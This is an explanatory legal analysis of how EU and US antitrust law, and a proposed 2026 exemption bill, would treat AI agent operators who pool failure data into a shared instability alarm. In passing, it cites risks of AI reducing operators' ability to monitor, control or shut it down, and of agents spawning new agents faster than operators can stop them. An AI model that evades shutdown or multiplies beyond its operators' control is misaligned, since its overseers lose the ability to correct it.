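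The operators could notify the agencies of the trial, then request a business review letter for the permanent alarm. By the time of the request, they would have evidence for the benefits they claim.

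## When European competition law allows competitors to exchange data

EU competition law covers any agreement that may affect trade between member states, wherever the companies are based, so a favourable letter from the US Justice Department would not protect the operators in Europe. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's highest court has ruled several times on data exchanges between competitors, and the Commission has published detailed guidance on them.

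### Article 101

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Contact between competitors that makes their conduct less independent can be a concerted practice even without an agreement or plan. If a company receives a rival's sensitive data and stays in the market, the authorities may presume that it used the data unless it objected openly or reported the exchange. The company cannot rebut this presumption simply by saying that its sales team ignored the data.

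A *restriction by object*, such as price fixing, is harmful enough by nature that an authority need not examine its effects. To prove a *restriction by effect*, the authority must compare the market with how it would have worked without the exchange. Actual and likely future effects both count if they are significant.

A restriction is still lawful if the companies can prove that it meets all four conditions for exemption.

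1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. It restricts competition no more than the benefit requires.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for an exemption, although the Commission considers this very unlikely for a cartel. US courts, by contrast, accept no justification for a per se violation.

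### Tractors, borrowers and bank loans

Eight manufacturers and importers with 87% to 88% of the UK tractor market set up an exchange based on the forms that dealers and independent importers filed to register new tractors. A data-processing company turned the forms into reports on each member's sales by model, dealer territory and postcode area. National figures were available daily. In *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992), the European Commission found that the exchange broke European competition law. Four companies had about 80% of the market, demand was flat or falling, and a newcomer needed about 120 sales outlets to cover the country.

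In *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision against the exchange, although the Commission had not shown that the exchange had actually harmed competition. In such a concentrated market, the figures let each member follow its rivals' positions and strategies. The Court relied on the fact that the figures were business secrets, that members received them at short intervals, and that customers and other suppliers could not see them. It distinguished an earlier case in which wood pulp producers had announced prices every quarter, because buyers could use those announcements.

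The exchange also put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they had to either stay out and have less information than their rivals or join and reveal their sales to all of them.

However, the Commission did not object in principle to totals for the whole industry, even weekly ones broken down by county, because they identified no company's sales. It objected only when a figure covered fewer than ten tractors. The decision is encouraging for operators in a concentrated market, but it is more than thirty years old, and hourly totals are far more frequent than weekly ones.

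In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), the European Court of Justice considered a Spanish register through which lenders would share information about borrowers' debts and missed payments. It held that such a register does not restrict competition by object. In principle, the register does not restrict competition by effect either, provided the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. The Court reasoned that the register reduces uncertainty about whether borrowers will repay, but not about how rival lenders will compete.

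The operators could argue that their alarm also concerns a shared risk. The analogy is imperfect, because a missed payment is a fact about a borrower, while a count of failed tasks partly reflects how much business an operator has. The Spanish court also described the market in its case as fragmented, which the operators' market is not.

The most recent of the three cases, *Banco BPN*, concerned 14 Portuguese banks that exchanged data every month from 2002 to 2013. The data included current and planned credit spreads (the margin a bank adds to its own cost of borrowing), the risk factors used to set them, and the amount each bank had lent the previous month. The Portuguese competition authority fined the banks €225 million without alleging that they had agreed on prices. In its press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), the European Court of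 Justice explains that an exchange can be a restriction by object without any such agreement if the information is confidential and *strategic*, meaning that it could reveal how a competitor intends to compete. Plans to change credit spreads fitted that description, but the Court left the final decision to the Portuguese competition court.

Wingerter (2024) notes in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung* that the ruling concerned concentrated markets with barriers to entry. In *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025), the law firm Noerr still sees a growing risk for companies, partly because an authority that finds a restriction by object does not have to prove harm.

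The lending volumes are more relevant to the operators than the credit spreads because, like failure counts, they described the past. The Court still said that banks could combine them with other information to work out one another's plans. The operators should therefore check whether each proposed output, even if it looks harmless by itself, could become strategic when combined with what rivals already know from status pages, product launches and market estimates.

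### What the Commission's 2023 guidelines require

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors. They took effect on 21 July 2023 with a rewritten chapter on information exchange, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023). They offer no safe harbor based on the number of contributors or the age of the data, so each exchange needs its own assessment.

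The European Commission lists prices, costs, capacity, output, market shares and customers as potentially sensitive information, but generally not non-confidential technical matters such as standards and safety issues. The operators could therefore agree on what counts as a failed task and share artificial test logs with little risk. Their actual counts of failed tasks are closer to output and capacity data, especially if they include requests refused for lack of computing power. Inaccuracy would not be a defence, because false figures can also influence competitors.

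Aggregating data usually makes an exchange safe, but the Commission makes an exception when a few companies hold a large share of the market. In a very tight and stable oligopoly, even a combined price figure can support a cartel. If the figure falls, the members know that somebody has cut prices, and they can retaliate against everyone without finding out who did it. If failures roughly reflect market share and the five operators are the whole market, the largest four have 92% of it, more than the four tractor companies had. But a failure total is much less useful to a cartel than a price, because it can rise for many reasons unrelated to competition.

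The Commission says that more **frequent** exchange of information may allow companies to coordinate even in an unstable market, and that automated real-time exchange gives the greatest competitive advantage. Collusion is harder in a market with rapid growth, new products and new entrants, such as the market for AI agents. This is one of the operators' best arguments, but exchanging hourly totals could weaken it. A hidden alarm that goes off in 1% of hours would give them about seven signals a month instead of 720 totals.

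How old data must be to count as historical depends on how the industry sets prices. The Commission may treat data as historical if their age is several times the length of a typical pricing cycle or contract. In some past cases it accepted data more than a year old. If operators renew contracts annually, totals from three months ago are still recent, and even a two-year delay might be too short.

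Information is **publicly available** only if competitors and customers can get it easily and cheaply. Even then, companies may break the rules by exchanging it in more detail or more often than the public receives it. Listing outages on A's status page does not make A's hourly failure counts public.

The Commission also recommends that members of a data pool see only their own data and the final combined results, and that the pool collect only what its purpose requires. An independent third party, called a *trustee*, can run the pool. The guidelines do not discuss secret sharing, but it meets the Commission's recommendations for technical safeguards and also hides the counts from the trustee. A trustee that knowingly helps companies collude can itself be liable, so a university running server Y would want to review the program and its outputs.

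Companies can also set up a *clean team*, a small group of employees who take no part in commercial decisions and follow strict confidentiality rules. B could send the details of an alarm only to its reliability engineers, not to its sales staff.

### Applying the rules to the five operators

The Commission's example of a data pool for essential medical products resembles the operators' plan. In it, producers facing frequent shortages want to combine data on supply, demand, stocks and capacity. The Commission says the exchange would not in principle be a restriction by object, because its purpose is to relieve shortages, but that it could still restrict competition by effect. The Commission suggests that a consultancy collect the data and return only combined results, that every producer have access, and that the exchange end when the threat of shortages is no longer urgent.

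The operators could follow most of this. The alarm is meant to be permanent, but they could give the agreement a fixed term and renew it only if tests showed the alarm was still useful.

A published hourly total seems unlikely to be a restriction by object, since it identifies no operator and reveals no plans. It is more likely to be found to restrict competition by effect because, as in the tractor case, a few large companies would receive frequent figures that their customers could not see. The operators might seek an exemption on the ground that fewer agents failed, and the Commission accepts that sharing data can make a market more resilient. But they would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, which would be difficult if a hidden alarm gave the same warning.

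A hidden alarm would also largely solve the newcomer's dilemma. The newcomer would get the warning without revealing its position, because rivals would learn almost nothing from an alarm, whereas published totals would show them roughly how large the new member is.

Any agreement on how to respond to an alarm needs its own assessment. The Commission could treat the half-speed rule in the earlier example as a restriction by object.

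### The United Kingdom and recent statements on AI

The UK has nearly the same rule in the Chapter I prohibition of the Competition Act 1998. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on agreements between competitors in August 2023, and decided to take UK case law into account in it. The CMA and UK courts must normally stay consistent with EU judgments from before 2021, so the tractor and credit register cases still carry weight. They may consider *Banco BPN*, which came later, but do not have to follow it.

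European officials have said little about safety cooperation between AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That month, the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI mitigates risk and raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360. An official who sees competition as a safeguard may be suspicious of a joint slowdown. A shared alarm fits that view better, because each company still decides for itself how to respond.

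Neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have issued guidance specifically on such cooperation, so the general rules apply.

### Designing one pool for both systems

| Design choice | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Independent servers that see no operator's count | Helps | Helps |
| A hidden alarm instead of an hourly total | Helps | Helps |
| Each operator decides how to respond | Helps | Helps |
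| At least five contributors, none above 25% | Met two conditions of the former safety zone | Helps, but guarantees nothing |
| Publishing totals after three months | Roughly met the former safety zone's age limit | Probably too soon if contracts last a year |
| Results only for operators that report | The Justice Department criticised this in Agri Stats | Acceptable if any operator can join on fair terms |
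| Asking the authorities beforehand | Business review letter | Informal guidance on novel questions, if the Commission agrees to give it |

The operators would therefore have little reason to build separate alarms for the two systems. For research data, they should use the longer European delay.

EU and US law conflict mainly over who receives the results. EU law lets a pool charge a fair fee and require members to contribute data, while US enforcers saw a similar rule at Agri Stats as an aid to coordination. The operators could avoid this conflict by announcing alarms to everyone at once, including customers and operators outside the pool. They could then no longer withhold results from members that don't report, so the contract would need another penalty for missing reports.

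## Antitrust exemptions for sharing security and AI risk information

A 2015 law exempts rival companies from US antitrust law when they share technical details of cyberattacks with one another. In July 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to do much the same for certain risks from AI. The bill could give operators A to E firmer protection than a business review letter, which does not stop customers or states from suing. But it would cover their alarm only in some circumstances, and Congress has struggled even to keep the 2015 law in force.

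### From a policy statement to a statute

By 2014 lawyers were warning companies that telling rivals about cyberattacks might break antitrust law. In April of that year the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement to reassure the companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article supporting the 2026 bill, quotes the agencies' view that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. That reasoning clearly covers the address of a malicious server, but it applies less well to an hourly count of failed tasks, because the count partly depends on the operator's output.

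The statement described only how two federal agencies would use their powers. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue, so Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which became law 20 months later. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another deal with a threat. The Act does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans. Its main benefit was certainty about what was legal, and Just Security concedes that it may not have changed much about what was legal.

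The Act could protect some of what the operators want to share. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm an information system. If A finds a malicious message that makes agents retry endlessly, it can send the details to B under the Act's protection. If a faully model update is making the agents retry, nobody has attacked anything, and the Act probably does not apply. An alarm on the variance of failures would go off in both cases, before anyone knew the cause.

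Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need for AI, though he would like Congress to add attacks such as distillation. His argument is stronger for attacks on AI systems than for accidents among agents.

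### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. The dates of the two lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which cites official guidance.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
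| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The second extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That formally closed the gaps, but a company deciding whether to share information in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would close them. Five operators exchanging hourly figures would have made that decision about 1,000 times during the first lapse.

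Daniel said he had not seen much change in how companies shared information without a long-term renewal. This suggests that established groups do not depend heavily on the exemption, although they may have expected Congress to restore it. He also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from sharing more or from starting to share, as a new pool of operators would be doing.

The third extension was part of a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In early December, it was still unclear whether the Act would survive beyond 11 December. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee,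 has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Trump administration officials have asked for a straightforward extension. On 1 November, 35 business groups wrote to the negotiators in support of the ten-year version.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Paul will lose his chairmanship in January, but the Act expires before then. Another short extension looks more likely than a ten-year one, given how Congress has handled the last three deadlines. So the operators should not build a permanent service that is lawful only while the Act is in force.

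### What the 2026 bill would protect

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill modelled partly on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect two or more organisations that exchange information or assistance about any of six risks. The right-hand column below shows how each risk applies to instability among agents.

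| Covered risk | Would agent instability count? |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, weaponises or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Only if one of those countries was involved |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | No |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant impact on security or on national public health or safety | Yes, if agents could overload such a service |
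| AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down | Yes, if operators might be unable to stop their agents |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Rarely |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates any of these risks or benefits one of the four countries | Yes, if an attacker could take over agents and cause such harm |

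"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a university that ran server Y for the operators would be providing it and could claim the exemption itself. The bill also uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which covers state laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones. The exemption would therefore protect the operators against many claims that a favourable letter from the Justice Department would not prevent.

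The protection applies only if companies exchange the information in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. However, the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the activity to serve other purposes.

A company that receives information must use it for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If B's sales staff used an alarm to decide when to approach A's customers, B could lose its exemption, but A would not automatically lose its own.

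The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the operators carry the burden of proof. Someone could still sue the five operators, who would then have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. The lawsuit could last years and require them to disclose internal emails. The program and its record of past alarms would again be useful evidence.

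The information-sharing exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 Act, the bill does not also list customer lists or competitive plans, and it does not list output or capacity either. A plaintiff might argue that failure counts are cost information because every failed task wastes computing power, but a count contains no prices or dollar costs. The argument would be weaker still against a yes-or-no alarm.

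Even if the companies prove their case, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction by showing that their conduct broke antitrust law and was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. This might happen, for example, if a faulty alarm repeatedly led operators to shut down agents that hospitals relied on.

### Whether an instability alarm would qualify

The definitions favour the operators in two ways. A covered risk is the *potential* for AI to do harm, so operators can share information before a service fails. The permitted purposes also include identifying, analysing and preventing a risk as well as responding to it, and a warning statistic fits these purposes fairly well.

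Suppose agents from all five operators book appointments, order supplies and handle insurance claims through systems that hospitals share. A wave of retries could make those systems unusable for a day, so an alarm meant to catch such a wave has a good case for the exemption. So does an alarm meant to detect agents that start new agents faster than the operators can shut them down, because that threatens the operators' control over the agents. An alarm for an ordinary surge of failures does not have a good case, as long as each company can switch off its own agents.

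When the shopping agents in the marketplace example all move from one seller to the next, sellers lose money and buyers pay erratic prices. But nobody's health is at risk, and the operators could stop the agents at any time. Earlier versions of the exemption would have covered a significant impact on "national economic security", but the bill dropped those words. The operators could argue that the remaining word "security" is broad enough to include the economy, but a court might take the omission as deliberate. Even under the earlier wording, the operators would have needed to show that AI threatened critical infrastructure, which an online shop usually is not.

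The harder problem is that the hourly total would rise in any of these cases, whether the cause was a hospital system, a marketplace or a badly written update. Suppose the alarm goes off seven times a month and only one alarm involves a critical service. The operators could say that they built it for that one and cannot know in advance which it will be. A plaintiff would answer that they mostly use it to avoid wasted retries and keep customers happy, and that this is more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. The plaintiff would have a good point, especially if the operators had told investors how much money the alarm saved.

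The operators would be in a better position if they counted only failures on calls to hospitals, power companies and other critical services. If these made up 5,000 of the 100,000 hourly failures and fluctuated in proportion, their standard deviation would be 250. Adding the user-level privacy noise of 28 described earlier would still lower the measured autocorrelation only from 0.80 to about 0.79. Rivals would also learn less about one another's total business from this narrower count.

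But the narrower count has drawbacks. One operator might handle nearly all the hospital traffic, and its rivals would then learn more about its traffic from a published total and gain less from pooling. The operators would need to agree on which services count as critical, and some agents call a service through an intermediary that hides where the request ends up. A cascade that began among shopping agents and then reached a hospital system would show up later in the narrow count than in the full one. The group might reasonably run both counts, seeking the exemption for the narrow one and relying on ordinary antitrust law for the full one.

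Announcing alarms to everyone at once helps with US and European concerns about one-sided access, but it is hard to combine with internal controls because B cannot keep a public alarm from its sales staff. The operators could publish only the alarm itself and restrict any diagnostic details to engineers, so that the controls would still protect those details.

### Attempts to attach the exemption to the defense bill

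Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often try to attach other measures to it. Latta offered an early version of the exemption in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted another version as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. Its text appears with that day's other Senate business in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate could take it up later.

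| | June House amendment | 13 July Senate amendment | 23 July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on infrastructure that count | Security, economic security, public health or safety | The same | Security, public health or safety |
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information to coordinate strategies | The same | Coordinate or make agreements |
| Who must receive notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The Attorney General | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |

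The final version is less useful to the operators for sharing warnings because it covers fewer kinds of disruption, but more useful for coordinating responses because it explicitly allows agreements.

Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment on 13 July. The Senate's own defense bill failed a procedural vote the next day, and they introduced the separate bill nine days later. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year. By early December, there was no public sign that the final version would include the exemption.

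The separate bill has not moved far either. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists introduction as the Senate version's only action. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists four Democrats and seven Republicans across both chambers as sponsors or cosponsors, and endorsements from Google, Health-ISAC and several AI safety groups.

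### Sharing a warning and agreeing on a response

The bill lets companies exchange information about a covered risk without telling the government. Before they coordinate to delay or limit the release, use or development of AI, however, they must send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The sponsors' summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), describes advance notice as a requirement before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits.

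Assuming that the alarm concerns a covered risk, the operators' options would probably fall as follows.

| What the operators agree to do | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|
| Compute and distribute an alarm | Protected without notice |
| Each investigate its own systems after an alarm | Probably protected without notice |
| Lend engineers to trace the cause | Protected without notice, as assistance |
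| Make all agents wait longer before retrying | Possibly a limit on use, so notice would be prudent |
| Run all agents at half speed for an hour | Protected only with prior notice |
| Raise prices while systems are under strain | Not protected |

The bill does not require the Justice Department to approve the plan, and it sets no waiting period after notice. In principle, the operators could agree on the half-speed rule, notify the department and follow the rule an hour later. But they could hardly write a new notice during a cascade, so they would want a single notice to cover every future alarm. The bill asks for details of the particular risk, so it is unclear whether a standing rule would be specific enough.

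A shared warning can also make independent decisions look like an agreement. Suppose the alarm sounds at 2 p.m. and all five operators have slowed their agents by 2:15. Each may have decided by itself to slow down, and the law allows companies to react independently to the same news. But a plaintiff could point to the shared alarm, the identical timing and any messages between engineers, and ask a jury to infer a secret deal. Each operator should therefore write its own response plan beforehand, keep it from the others, and record who made the decision and why. It would also help if the operators sometimes responded differently.

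In September 2026 plaintiffs filed a class action alleging an agreement to slow AI development. No court has probably ruled yet on whether an agreement existed or broke the law. The case concerns an alleged limit on output, which antitrust law treats far more severely than an exchange of technical data, so even a victory for the plaintiffs would not make a shared alarm unlawful. The 2026 bill might not help the defendants even if Congress passed it, because it protects a coordinated delay only when the companies notify the Justice Department before they begin.

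### The case for an exemption

A Just Security article argues that antitrust law deters useful cooperation even where a court would probably allow it. An engineer who discovers a weakness that also affects a rival's model needs an answer from the company's lawyers within hours. The lawyers must apply a case-by-case test and have had no general guidelines since December 2024. They can also expect more blame for approving a call that leads to a lawsuit than for refusing to allow the call. Small companies may not be able to afford the analysis at all. The article's writers are also advocates. They developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

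The best evidence cited that antitrust law deters sharing is testimony from Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum. He told Congress that members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony is more specific than the usual claim that companies feel nervous, and he runs the meetings. It also fits press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange signs of distillation, which helps them identify it.

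The testimony can't show how much antitrust law matters compared with other obstacles, because a company that doesn't want to help its competitors has an incentive to cite antitrust law instead. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes the broader argument that competition pushes AI developers to build more powerful systems quickly, which may lead each to spend less on safety than it would if its rivals also spent more. Joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could counteract this, but companies may avoid them for fear of an antitrust investigation. Felstead looks for ways to adapt US antitrust policy to such cooperation without giving up its core principles. The argument supports agreements on safety measures more directly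 than it supports an alarm based on pooled telemetry, because an operator doesn't gain a lead over its rivals by declining to compute a correlation.

Some arguments for an exemption apply less to the operators than to safety researchers. Just Security objects that business review letters take months and that notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits only formal ventures. But the operators would need months anyway to agree on definitions and test the alarm, and they would sign a written contract. The strongest argument for exempting them is the risk of private lawsuits. A customer could still sue for three times its losses despite a letter or new guidelines, and a company that expects only a modest benefit from an alarm may not take that risk.

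### Why many experts prefer guidance

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow AI releases. Most opposed a formal exemption for such agreements, though many wanted guidance from antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", but thought guidance might help, perhaps including prompt replies to requests for business review letters. Another thought a business review letter would suit the issue well, and a third suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law.

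The respondent with the most developed answer argued that if courts could excuse a loss of competition because it made the public safer, companies might ask them to excuse it for many other social goals too. The respondent thought that the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers' bidding rule arguably forbids weighing safety against competition, and that agencies are not equipped to do it. The respondent still wanted agencies to issue guidance, because they can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

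That flexibility also makes guidance unreliable. When the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them, companies immediately lost the reassurance the guidelines had given. A statute with an expiry date can be just as unreliable, as the 2015 Act has shown, so the choice between a law and guidance matters less for stability than either side suggests.

The experts were asked about slowing down, not exchanging data, so their opposition to an exemption is little evidence of how they would view a shared alarm. Several of them thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and an alarm that leaves every company free to act is easier to defend under that rule than a joint delay.

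New guidance could come fairly soon, because the agencies are working on a replacement for the 2000 guidelines. According to Just Security, groups and experts including RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center asked the agencies to address AI security. In April the Trump administration also promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The operators should ask for something more specific, such as an example in which independent servers compute a statistic from several rivals' data and release only an alarm. An agency can give such an example without creating an exemption, as the European Commission did for a data pool for medical products.

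### Objections to slowdowns and objections to sharing data

Critics of cooperation between AI companies often have slowdowns in mind. An agreement to release models later would let every participant spend less on racing, protect sales of existing models and leave customers waiting, whether or not it made anyone safer. The participants would also judge how dangerous their own products were. These concerns may explain FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's doubts about companies that want both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. A company that asks for both could end up with rules that burden newcomers and permission to compete less with its established rivals.

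Supporters of the bill can answer part of this objection. Companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay and prove their purpose in court, and the Attorney General can ask a judge to stop them. But the department might find it very hard to judge whether a risk justified a delay of two months or six, because the companies would hold most of the evidence.

These concerns don't justify forbidding a shared alarm, which by itself delays nothing. The objections to sharing data are different and rest on cases such as Agri Stats. Regular, reliable figures can help rivals predict one another, and a sales team could use them the same way even if they were labelled as safety data. Outsiders would find it hard to check a company's internal controls. Under the bill, enforcers might not know that an exchange existed, because companies that only share information need not notify anyone.

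That omission makes sense for urgent warnings about a malicious server, but less so for a permanent exchange of hourly figures, where the companies have plenty of time to report their plans. Congress could improve the bill by requiring notice of any continuous exchange between competitors, including the program that computes the results and a list of who receives them. This rule would place little burden on the operators, and it would let the Justice Department object to a published total without objecting to a hidden alarm. The operators could also offer the same information voluntarily.
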